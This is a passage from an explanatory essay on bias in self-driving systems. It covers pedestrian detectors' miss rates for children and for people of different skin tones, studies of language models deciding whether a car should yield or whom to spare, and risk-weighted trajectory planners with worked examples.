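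The gaps researchers have measured in hiring decisions are far smaller than the exchange rates would suggest. The newer chat models that favoured Black applicants did so by a few percentage points in most tests. A résumé gives a model many other reasons to accept or reject someone, whereas the questions about terminal illness give it only the group and the number of people to compare.

An experiment can also build a real trade-off into each choice within a task. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) did this for animals with HarvestBench, a simulation in which a model runs two tractors during a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it or use extra fuel to go around it. Nine models killed between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals, although all of them were competent at avoiding rocks that cause damage. A comparable test for people could have a model schedule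 patients for a clinic, vary only their nationality, and count the minutes of delay the model imposes on each group.

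## Pedestrian detectors and the people they miss

The camera software in a self-driving car is meant to detect everyone in view, not to choose between people as language models did when researchers asked them whose lives to save. Its label is unusually clear-cut, because there either is or isn't a person at a given spot in the picture. Yet in a test of eight detectors, the software missed children nearly twice as often as adults. The same study's claim about darker-skinned people made headlines in 2023 but disappeared when the researchers revised their results.

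### How a detector finds people

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, or *boxes*, each with a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. It learns from street photographs in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then examine each one. Others, such as the YOLO series, do everything in one pass, which is faster. The network produces far more boxes than there are people, so the software removes near-duplicates and discards boxes that score below a threshold.

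To test a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, using a measure of overlap called *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Suppose the hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. The detector has found this person by the usual standard of 0.5, but not by a strict standard of 0.75. The *miss rate* is the share of pedestrians for whom the detector has no matching box.

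The miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. With no threshold, the small version of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% of them, compared with 31.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. If a child typically scores 0.4 and an adult 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 discards the detection of the child and keeps that of the adult, although the network responded to both. A lower threshold would keep both, but the car may then brake for pedestrians who don't exist.

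### How groups can differ without a group label

Nothing in this process refers to age, sex or skin colour, but some people are harder to detect than others. Size is the simplest reason. In an ordinary camera, a person of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears

$$h = \frac{fH}{d}$$

pixels tall, where $f$ depends on the lens and sensor. If $f$ is 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres who is 25 metres away is 70 pixels tall, and a child of 1.10 metres beside them is 44. The child reaches 70 pixels only at 15.7 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the difference in about two thirds of a second, which is time it could have spent braking.

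Lighting matters because a detector relies on differences in brightness between a person and the background. A dark coat stands out against snow but blends into a wet road at night, so how light or dark someone's clothing and skin are can make them easier or harder to detect, depending on the background.

The training data can also favour one group, because a group that rarely appears adds little to the total error and gives the network fewer examples to learn from.

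### Skin tone and badly fitting boxes

The first widely noted finding on skin tone came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They used BDD100K, a set of American driving images, and sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades how skin reacts to sunlight, counting types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Nobody could judge skin tone reliably in tiny pictures, so they kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

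They measured average precision across all confidence scores. This measure rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it marks things that aren't people. Eight detectors trained on everyday photographs averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people under the strict standard for how closely the detector's box must overlap the correct one. Under the usual standard, they averaged 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of general photographs, shows a similar but milder pattern. One detector found 99.0% of people with the lightest skin and 98.2% of those with the darkest under the usual standard, compared with 93.3% and 90.1% under the strict one.

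A badly fitting box can still matter. If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box that cuts off someone's feet makes that person seem farther away than they are. But this is a much smaller problem than failing to detect the person.

Wilson and colleagues calculated that, with only 100 darker-skinned people in their sample, their estimate for that group could be off by up to 17 points. Confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned people and 12,000 lighter-skinned ones. They took some reassurance from finding the gap in all eight detectors, but this is weaker evidence than it might be because every detector was tested on the same 100 people, and a few difficult pictures could have caused errors in all of them.

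The researchers also looked for causes. Removing partly hidden people left a gap of 12.5 points at the strict standard. Darkness did not explain it either. At night, a detector trained on BDD100K did better on darker-skinned people, though there were only 15 of them. (Khoshkdahan and colleagues nevertheless cite the study for lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light.)

In the training images, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 3.5 to 1. When the researchers tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned people in training, strict precision for that group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%. It also rose for lighter-skinned people, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap narrowed only from about six points to five. The smaller group's low weight in the training objective therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

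### The figure that changed

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested four general object detectors and four built for pedestrians on 8,311 images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, leaving out anyone under 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. They produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. Only BDD100K had skin-tone labels, which covered 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. These counts are identical to those in the training images that Wilson and colleagues had labelled, so the best-known figures on skin tone come from one dataset and one labelling effort.

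The first version of the study, in 2023, reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for darker-skinned than for lighter-skinned people. King's College London publicised both results in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and The Next Web (2023) repeated them.

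In the 2024 version, the gap for children is 20.14 points. The gap between women and men is 1.19 points, which is not statistically significant. The gap for skin tone is 0.44 points, with the detectors missing lighter-skinned people slightly more often.

The two versions' miss rates in dry weather show where the old gap came from:

| Detector | 2023, lighter skin | 2023, darker skin | 2024, lighter skin | 2024, darker skin |
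|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Average of all eight | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Two detectors accounted for about 6.4 of the 7.4 points. In the revision, their miss rates for darker-skinned people fell by around 30 points, while the other six detectors' rates hardly changed. This drop is unexplained. An error in processing the two detectors' output seems more likely to me than a real bias that only two of eight detectors had. But all four general detectors also missed fewer men in the revision, so the researchers may have switched to stronger versions of the networks.

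King's College London blamed a 7.5-point gap on training images that contain more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. That explanation was reasonable, but the revision removed the gap even though nobody had balanced the images. A group that makes up a small share of the data is not always missed more often.

The average of 0.44 also combines gaps in opposite directions. The four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. With 789 darker-skinned people in the sample, chance alone moves the gap by nearly two points for a detector that misses 30% of people overall. Some detectors may still have a modest bias in either direction.

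### Children, and women at night

These are the average miss rates of the eight detectors in the revised study. The skin-tone rows come only from BDD100K, so they can't be compared with the other rows.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
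| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The result for children is much stronger than the one for skin tone. Every detector missed children more often than adults in every dataset, and 30 of the 32 comparisons were statistically significant, even though the sample contained only 591 children. Better detectors did not close the gap. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children.

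Li and colleagues attribute this to size, because both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have small boxes. Size probably explains much of the gap. Testing whether it explains all of it would require comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the gap remained, the scarcity of children in training images would be a plausible cause. The 50-pixel minimum may also make the gap look smaller than it is on a street. With the camera in the earlier example, the minimum excludes adults beyond 35 metres and small children beyond 22, so the children in the test were probably closer to the camera than many of the adults.

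Parked cars make detectors even more likely to miss children, because a bonnet that hides an adult's legs can hide nearly all of a five-year-old. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

By day, the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate. At night, the miss rate was 3.37 percentage points higher for women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Size can't be the main reason, or the gap would also appear in daylight. The gap also grew in low-contrast images, so clothing might be involved, but the researchers did not label what people wore. Their contrast measure describes the whole image, not how well each person stands out from the background.

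In the revised results, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people at night 3.16 percentage points more often than darker-skinned people, although the university had also warned in its press release that the bias against darker-skinned people grows in poor light.

### Newer detectors and possible remedies

The 2025 test that included YOLOv12 broke its results down by pose and visibility, but not by age, sex or skin tone. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people in a walking posture. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, which is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it. These differences persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so they can't be explained by people appearing small in the image.

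Further training on pedestrian images reduced some of these problems in YOLOv12 and worsened others. In the small version, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 points before the training and by 20.9 points after it, but the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. Similarly, correcting Amsterdam's welfare model for nationality widened the gap for parents.

Wheelchair users may face a risk similar to the one children face. According to *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems, software can miss wheelchair users because of their low profile, or confuse them with small vehicles or stationary obstacles. Li and colleagues call for datasets that label disability as well as age, since nobody can measure a detection gap for a group that the labels leave out.

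Some researchers are using thermal cameras. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a detector designed to find children and adolescents in thermal images, and *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) combines thermal with ordinary images. Thermal cameras record heat, so they depend much less on street lighting. They should help at night, but a distant child is still small in a thermal image.

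Another approach is to accept that some people are at greater risk and have the car keep farther away from them. *VLM-VPI* (2026) multiplies the safety margin by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for older people. Compared with equal margins, conflicts (moments when a collision was less than two seconds away) fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for older people, though these counts are small. The method can't help a child the car hasn't detected. It also deliberately treats people differently by age, though few people would object to a car giving a child more room.

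### What this means for cars on the road

Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, said that carmakers keep their detection software secret but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they have the same biases. This is plausible for children, because they appear smaller than adults in any camera's images. The inference is much weaker for skin tone, because two of the eight detectors produced most of the gap.

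A self-driving car also uses more information than a single photograph. Many add radar, which uses radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neither needs daylight. The software also follows each person over many frames. Misses in successive frames are not independent, since whatever hides a child in one frame usually hides them in the next. If they were, a detector with the average miss rates above would miss an adult in five consecutive frames 0.08% of the time and a child 1.6% of the time. Both risks would be far smaller than for a single frame, but the child's would grow to more than twenty times the adult's. Tests on single camera images can't measure how much later a complete system detects a child than an adult, which would be more useful to know.

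Injury reports from working fleets don't fill this gap. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a self-driving car company. Waymo's report to the federal road safety regulator gives the severity of the pedestrian's injury, according to the summary in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The police identified the pedestrian as a woman, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The robotaxi had not hit her, so the case is not evidence of a detection failure.

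The regulator is investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software update stopped them from driving past school buses that had halted with their lights flashing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The inquiry concerns children's safety, but not whether the cars detect children. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. To learn whether robotaxis endanger children more than adults, the regulator would need the ages of the people they hit or nearly hit, and an estimate of how many children and adults they passed safely.

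## Language models deciding whether a car should stop

After a self-driving car detects a pedestrian at the kerb, its software has to decide whether to stop. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) found that Black men at a crossing in Portland, Oregon, waited 32% longer than White men for human drivers to let them cross. Some driving systems now include language models or similar models, which could have learned a similar bias from the human writing they were trained on.

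### How human drivers treat pedestrians

Three Black and three White men in their twenties took turns at the Portland crossing, 15 times each, wearing identical clothes. Goddard and colleagues reported in 2014 that the Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average and the White men 7.40. About two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with about one for a White man. The first car stopped at 48.8% of the Black men's crossings and 55.6% of the White men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap therefore came from the cars behind, whose drivers may have copied the one in front.

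Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing. The men stayed on the kerb, so the experiment measured courtesy, which leaves more room for prejudice than a legal duty does. It could not show whether the drivers were aware of any bias. With only three men in each group, one man's way of standing or looking at drivers could have shifted his group's average.

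Kahn, McMahon and colleagues repeated the experiment at another Portland crossing and included women (*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, 2017). Before the city marked the crossing, few drivers stopped for anyone, and race and gender made little difference. After the city added stripes and signs, many more drivers stopped, but they stopped less often for Black people than for White people, and less often for men than for women.

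### The same scene with a different pedestrian

In September 2026, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues published *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, in which they asked general-purpose models to make the same decision. Their benchmark, FairYield, has one test for text-only models and another for *vision-language models*, which also take images.

For the text test, the researchers chose 3,346 street photographs, each showing a single pedestrian near the car who began to cross in the next frame. A vision-language model described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of gender and dropped descriptions that revealed that the car needed to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then made copies of each scenario that differed only in a term added to describe the pedestrian, such as "female", "Muslim", "blind" or "elderly",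 and had the models decide whether the car should stop.

Qwen-3, an open model with 8 billion weights, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. These pedestrians did start to cross, so driving on would usually have been a mistake.

The other three models stopped for almost everyone. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped 95% of the time. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, and it also stopped less often for some age and disability groups. GPT-4o's differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. It stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslims, Christians or Sikhs, but a gap of half a percentage point is only about 16 of 3,157 scenarios.

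Only the description in the text changed, so this test isolates its effect. The word "female" made Qwen-3 more likely to drive on. But part of the drop from 92% to 61% comes from mentioning gender at all, since the model also stopped less often for men than for pedestrians of unstated gender.

The gap in stop rates reflects the decisions that matter to pedestrians, but it is a poor guide to how strongly a model is biased. The researchers took whichever answer, yes or no, had the higher probability. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% for an undescribed pedestrian and 45% for a woman. The decision flips although the probability moved by only ten points, and if many scenes are this close, a slight bias produces a large gap. Another model could drop from 99% to 60% and still stop every time. Llama could therefore have a considerable bias despite its near-perfect stop rates, because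 these scenes were too easy to reveal it.

The result for paralysed people may reflect a bad inference rather than a judgement that they matter less. A model might infer that a paralysed person can't walk into the road, even though the rest of the text describes that person trying to cross. But this can't explain why Qwen-3 also stopped unusually rarely for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, neither of which prevents someone from crossing a road.

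### Guessing who is in the picture

Changing one detail at a time is harder in photographs, so the researchers compared each vision-language model's decisions with its own guesses about the pedestrian's gender, skin tone and other characteristics. They first asked the model whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked whether the car should stop, and separately asked it to guess the pedestrian's characteristics.

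The models usually gave contradictory answers. After answering that the car needed to stop, Qwen-3-VL instructed it to stop in only about 30% of cases, SPHINX in 15%, Qwen-2.5-VL in 8% and LLaVA-NeXT in 1%. These figures are medians across the groups. A car that followed any of these models' instructions would be dangerous to everyone, regardless of the model's biases.

Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of pedestrians whose skin it classified as fair and for none of those it placed in the darkest category. Yoldas and colleagues compare this difference with the racial bias of American drivers. The model stopped more often for "brown" pedestrians (6%) than for "medium" ones, although they describe the stop rate as rising with the whiteness of the skin.

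This test does not isolate the effect of appearance, because the photographs differ in other ways. Imagine a model that stops for 12% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, regardless of skin colour. If four fifths of the people it labels "fair" appear in daytime pictures, its stop rate for them is

$$0.8 \times 12\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 10\%.$$

If four fifths of the people it labels "dark" appeared in night pictures, their rate would be 4%, and the gap would come entirely from the lighting. Asking the two preliminary questions makes the scenes more alike but not equal, and Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the scene may influence the results.

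The models also differ in which groups they stop for more often. Qwen-3-VL stopped more often for people it classified as women (35%) than as men (28%), whereas the text model Qwen-3 stopped more often for men. SPHINX stopped for 20% of the pedestrians it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. The models would not differ like this if they had simply inherited the habits of American drivers. Human drivers also do not share the text models' bias against disabled pedestrians. A 1992 experiment cited by Goddard and colleagues found that drivers stopped more readily for a pedestrian carrying a cane.

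GPT-4o refused to guess anyone's characteristics, so the researchers had to leave it out of the image test. Its refusal prevented this kind of audit but did not show that its decisions were fair.

Yoldas and colleagues suggest deleting personal descriptions before a model decides, but they did not test this. Deleting them could help in systems that first turn images into text. The model that wrote the scenarios mentioned gender 258 times without being asked, so such details do reach the model making the decision. But some descriptions are useful to a driver. A blind pedestrian can't see the car coming, and a child may run. Deleting "blind" or "child" would make the decisions more equal but would hide a good reason to be careful.

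### What commercial cars use

None of the models in FairYield was a deployed driving system, and all but GPT-4o had between 7 and 13 billion weights. By late 2026, however, many vehicles on the road, especially in China, had driving systems with a vision-language component.

Waymo used Google's Gemini to help train a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, according to *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). A faster network reacts immediately using cameras, lidar and radar. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls the vision-language model's contributions "hints" and considers such models too slow for real-time control. A diagram by Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo* shows both networks feeding the component that produces driving actions, so a bias in the slower one could in principle affect how the car drives.

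A separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It should catch a path that would hit someone, but it may not catch a car yielding less readily to some people than to others, because the law often lets the driver decide whether to yield, as it did at the Portland crossing.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing *end-to-end* networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Two Chinese carmakers, including Li Auto, use what they call vision-language-action models. In 2024, Li Auto paired an end-to-end network with a vision-language model (Gasgoo, *Li Auto rolls out ‘end-to-end + VLM’ smart driving system via OTA*). Its newer system combines perception, prediction and planning in one multimodal model (Li Auto, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended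 June 30, 2026*). The company's chief executive said that an update released on September 10 would cover nearly one million users (Internet Info Agency, *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10*, 2026).

XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA model on September 22 (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*) and in late November introduced a way to run it on another type of chip (Sia, *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*). Although the "L" in VLA stands for "language", XPENG (2026) says this version goes from vision to action without an intermediate step in language, so there is no sentence from which someone could delete the word "female". XPENG also describes it as a supervised system, so a human driver remains responsible for stopping.

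FairYield's numbers don't apply to any of these cars. Their makers have trained them on driving, which gives them evidence that a general-purpose model lacks about when pedestrians cross. But if that evidence comes from human drivers, it may reflect the habits that Goddard and colleagues observed. A maker could test for this by changing only the pedestrian's appearance in a simulated crossing and timing how long the car takes to give way.

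### The Moral Machine

A car that stops for everyone loses little more than time. Researchers have also asked people and language models what a car should do when it can't spare everyone. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.6 million answers from an online game with players in 233 countries and territories. In each round, a self-driving car's brakes failed and the player chose who would die. For example, the car could kill three elderly people crossing against a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers.

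The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness and social status. To measure the effect of each one, the researchers compared how often the players spared each kind of character, averaging over everything else in the scenarios. For age, the measure is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}),$$

and its value was 0.49. When one side is young and the other old, this means that the players saved the young side about 75% of the time. The other two strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets and for saving more people. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in Latin America. The players had chosen to take part, so they do not represent their countries.

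*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested four language models on these dilemmas, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the work to 52. The scenarios state both who dies and who lives, which avoids the ambiguity behind some of the exchange rates between lives. In this table, a positive number means a preference for the group named in the row.

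| Preference for | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | about −0.5 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 |

Like people, most of the larger models favoured saving humans and saving more lives, but many applied these preferences more rigidly. Several reversed the human preference for fit people, and the Claude models in the last column also favoured people of lower status. GPT-4o favoured the young less strongly than people did (0.2 against 0.5).

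*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic. The comparison with people is a little unfair, because it compares one model with the average of millions of players. If 55% of players always saved the women and 45% always saved the men, the average would be 0.1 even though each player always made the same choice. But a carmaker would install the same model in every car. With GPT-4's value of 0.4, the fleet would save the women 70% of the time.

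These choices also vary between versions of the same model. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), but a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). If a car relied on such a model, a routine update could switch it from protecting passengers to protecting pedestrians. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' preferences also varied with the language of the question. The models' explanations are unreliable too. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, why it had saved the less fit group, it often answered that fewer people would die, although the groups were the same size.

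GPT-4o stopped for nearly every pedestrian in the FairYield text test, but showed clear preferences in the Moral Machine, where it had to sacrifice somebody. A preference that appears in a forced choice may have little effect when the car can simply stop.

Larger models choose more as people do. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Takemoto tested 75 model configurations and measured the distance $D$ between each one's nine preferences and the human averages. With $S$ for the number of weights, the trend was

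$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, so halving the distance takes a model roughly a thousand times as large. Reasoning before answering also brings models closer, especially small ones.

Takemoto treats this as progress in moral judgement, but the players themselves treated people unequally. They favoured the young over the old, the fit over the unfit and executives over homeless people. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars make no distinction by personal features such as age, so a model that agreed perfectly with the players would break that rule.

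## How a self-driving car divides risk among people when it is uncertain

Few drivers ever face a choice like those in the Moral Machine, where the brakes have failed and somebody has to die, but everyone who drives changes other people's chances of getting hurt. A driver who moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to the oncoming traffic. This makes the cyclist slightly safer and the people in the other lane slightly less safe, although the driver will almost certainly hit neither.

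Human drivers adjust their position in the lane by habit, but in a self-driving car, software does this by following rules or training that engineers settled in advance. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes an example from a Google patent. A car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would be less severe. Goodall expects that over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked for their consent.

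### Putting a number on harm

Path-planning software typically generates many possible paths and picks one. To compare them it can use *expected harm*, the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated severity of the injury. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote a simple version of this objective as

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X),$$

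where $X$ is the set of things that could happen on one path, $P$ is the probability of each and $s$ is its severity. The probabilities are the hard part technically. Morally the hard part is $s$, because someone has to put death, injury and damage on a single scale.

The scale can also include time. Goodall cites values that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, which were \$9.4 million for preventing a death and \$13.30 for saving one person an hour of travel. At those values, one second of a lone passenger's time is worth about 0.4 cents. A planner using them would slow the car enough to lose a second only if that cut the chance of killing somebody by at least 1 in 2.5 billion. Any car that moves at all trades some risk of death for travel time, although calculating the rate sounds callous.

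The unit used to measure crash severity also matters. Goodall points out that if engineers used insurers' damage estimates, a car that had to hit one of two vehicles would hit the cheaper one. The hospital score had the same problem because it measured illness in dollars.

### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that estimates a separate risk for every road user around the car. It starts by sampling many paths the car could take over the next few moments. A neural network predicts where everyone else will go, giving a most likely path for each and a bell-shaped spread of alternatives around it. From these predictions the planner calculates the probability $p$ of a collision at each moment, and it multiplies this by the estimated harm $H$, which runs from 0 (nobody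 hurt) to 1. One person's risk on path $u$ is the highest value this product reaches:

$$R(u) = \max\big(p(u)\,H(u)\big)$$

The planner takes the maximum risk across moments because the risks at different moments are not independent. A pedestrian in danger now is in much the same danger a tenth of a second later, so adding the two risks would count the same danger twice.

The estimate of harm begins with $\Delta v$, the sudden change in speed that a collision causes. For road user A, hit by road user B, it is their relative speed $v_{\text{rel}}$ multiplied by B's share of their combined mass:

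$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_A^2 - 2 v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle of the collision. A logistic curve then turns this into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records and measured harm as the probability of a serious injury. One of the constants depends on the area of impact. They fitted separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles.

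If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The formula therefore assigns far more of the harm to the pedestrian, even without counting the protection that the car's steel body and seat belts give its passengers.

The planner next removes paths whose risk exceeds the *maximum acceptable risk*. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, the car stays behind. The planner then picks the remaining path with the best total score for risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, it chooses based on risk alone.

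The cost for risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $J_B$ | Least total risk | Average risk per person |
| $J_E$ | Equality | Average difference in risk between two people |
| $J_M$ | Care for the worst-off | The worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| $J_R$ | Responsibility | Risk to people who helped create the danger |

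The third term ignores probability, so a possible injury rated 0.6 would far outweigh risks of a few thousandths. To correct for this, the planner raises the injury value to a power. With a power of 10, for example, 0.6 becomes about 0.006.

The last term has a minus sign, so it reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who break traffic rules or drive heavy vehicles. Each person's share of responsibility stays below 1, since at 1 their risk would drop out of the average altogether. (The paper gives this term as a plain sum. It needs dividing by the number of people, as in the first term, or the planner could improve its score by endangering someone with a large share.)

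These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist 0.009, and another gives them 0.005 and 0.006. The first has the lower total, but the second is much more equal. A planner that weighs the two principles equally adds the average risk to the difference between the risks and picks the path with the lower score, which is the second (0.0065 against 0.013). That seems reasonable, but the same weights can also lead the planner to pick a path that is worse for both people. It would choose a path with a risk of 0.006 for each person over one with risks of 0.001 and 0.005, because the first scores 0.006 and the second 0.007. Philosophers have long raised this objection, called levelling down, to treating equality as a goal in itself. A smaller weight on equality would avoid the problem in this case.

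Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and they weighted the other principles equally.

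Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest. The selfish and ethical planners, which both accounted for risk, made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but the risk to others was significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, who still bore more risk than people in vehicles. The ethical planner's advantage over the selfish one was less clear in the collisions that occurred, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

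At the time of the university's announcement (TUM, 2023), the team had tested the planner only in simulations and was planning road tests with a research vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues did not propose final weights or a final risk limit because they want society to agree on them, though they also suggest that countries or even individual users might want different settings. Letting users choose is hard to reconcile with the planner's purpose, because passengers have a reason to choose settings that protect themselves at other people's expense.

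### The helmet problem

Goodall's 2014 article includes an early description of a problem for any planner that minimises harm. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet, it will hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. The philosopher Lin developed the case in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) and credited earlier versions of it.

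The problem doesn't require a certain crash. Suppose a car has to pass between two motorcyclists on a wet road. A collision would cause a harm of 0.8 to the rider without a helmet and 0.5 to the rider with one. The planner compares three paths:

| Path | Chance of hitting the bareheaded rider | Chance of hitting the helmeted rider | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between them | 2% | 2% | 0.026 |
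| Nearer the helmeted rider | 1% | 3% | 0.023 |
| Nearer the bareheaded rider | 3% | 1% | 0.029 |

If only one of two riders wears a helmet, the planner steers closer to that rider. The helmet lowers the estimated injury from a collision, so the same probability of a collision adds less to the expected harm. This happens even though the planner's objective contains no term for helmets and no preference between the riders.

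If neither rider wore a helmet and the car stayed in the middle, each would have a risk of 0.016. If one rider then put on a helmet and the car stayed where it was, that rider's risk would fall to 0.010. But the car moves toward the helmeted rider, so nearly all the reduction in risk goes to the rider without a helmet. The helmeted rider's risk falls only to 0.015, while the other rider's falls to 0.008.

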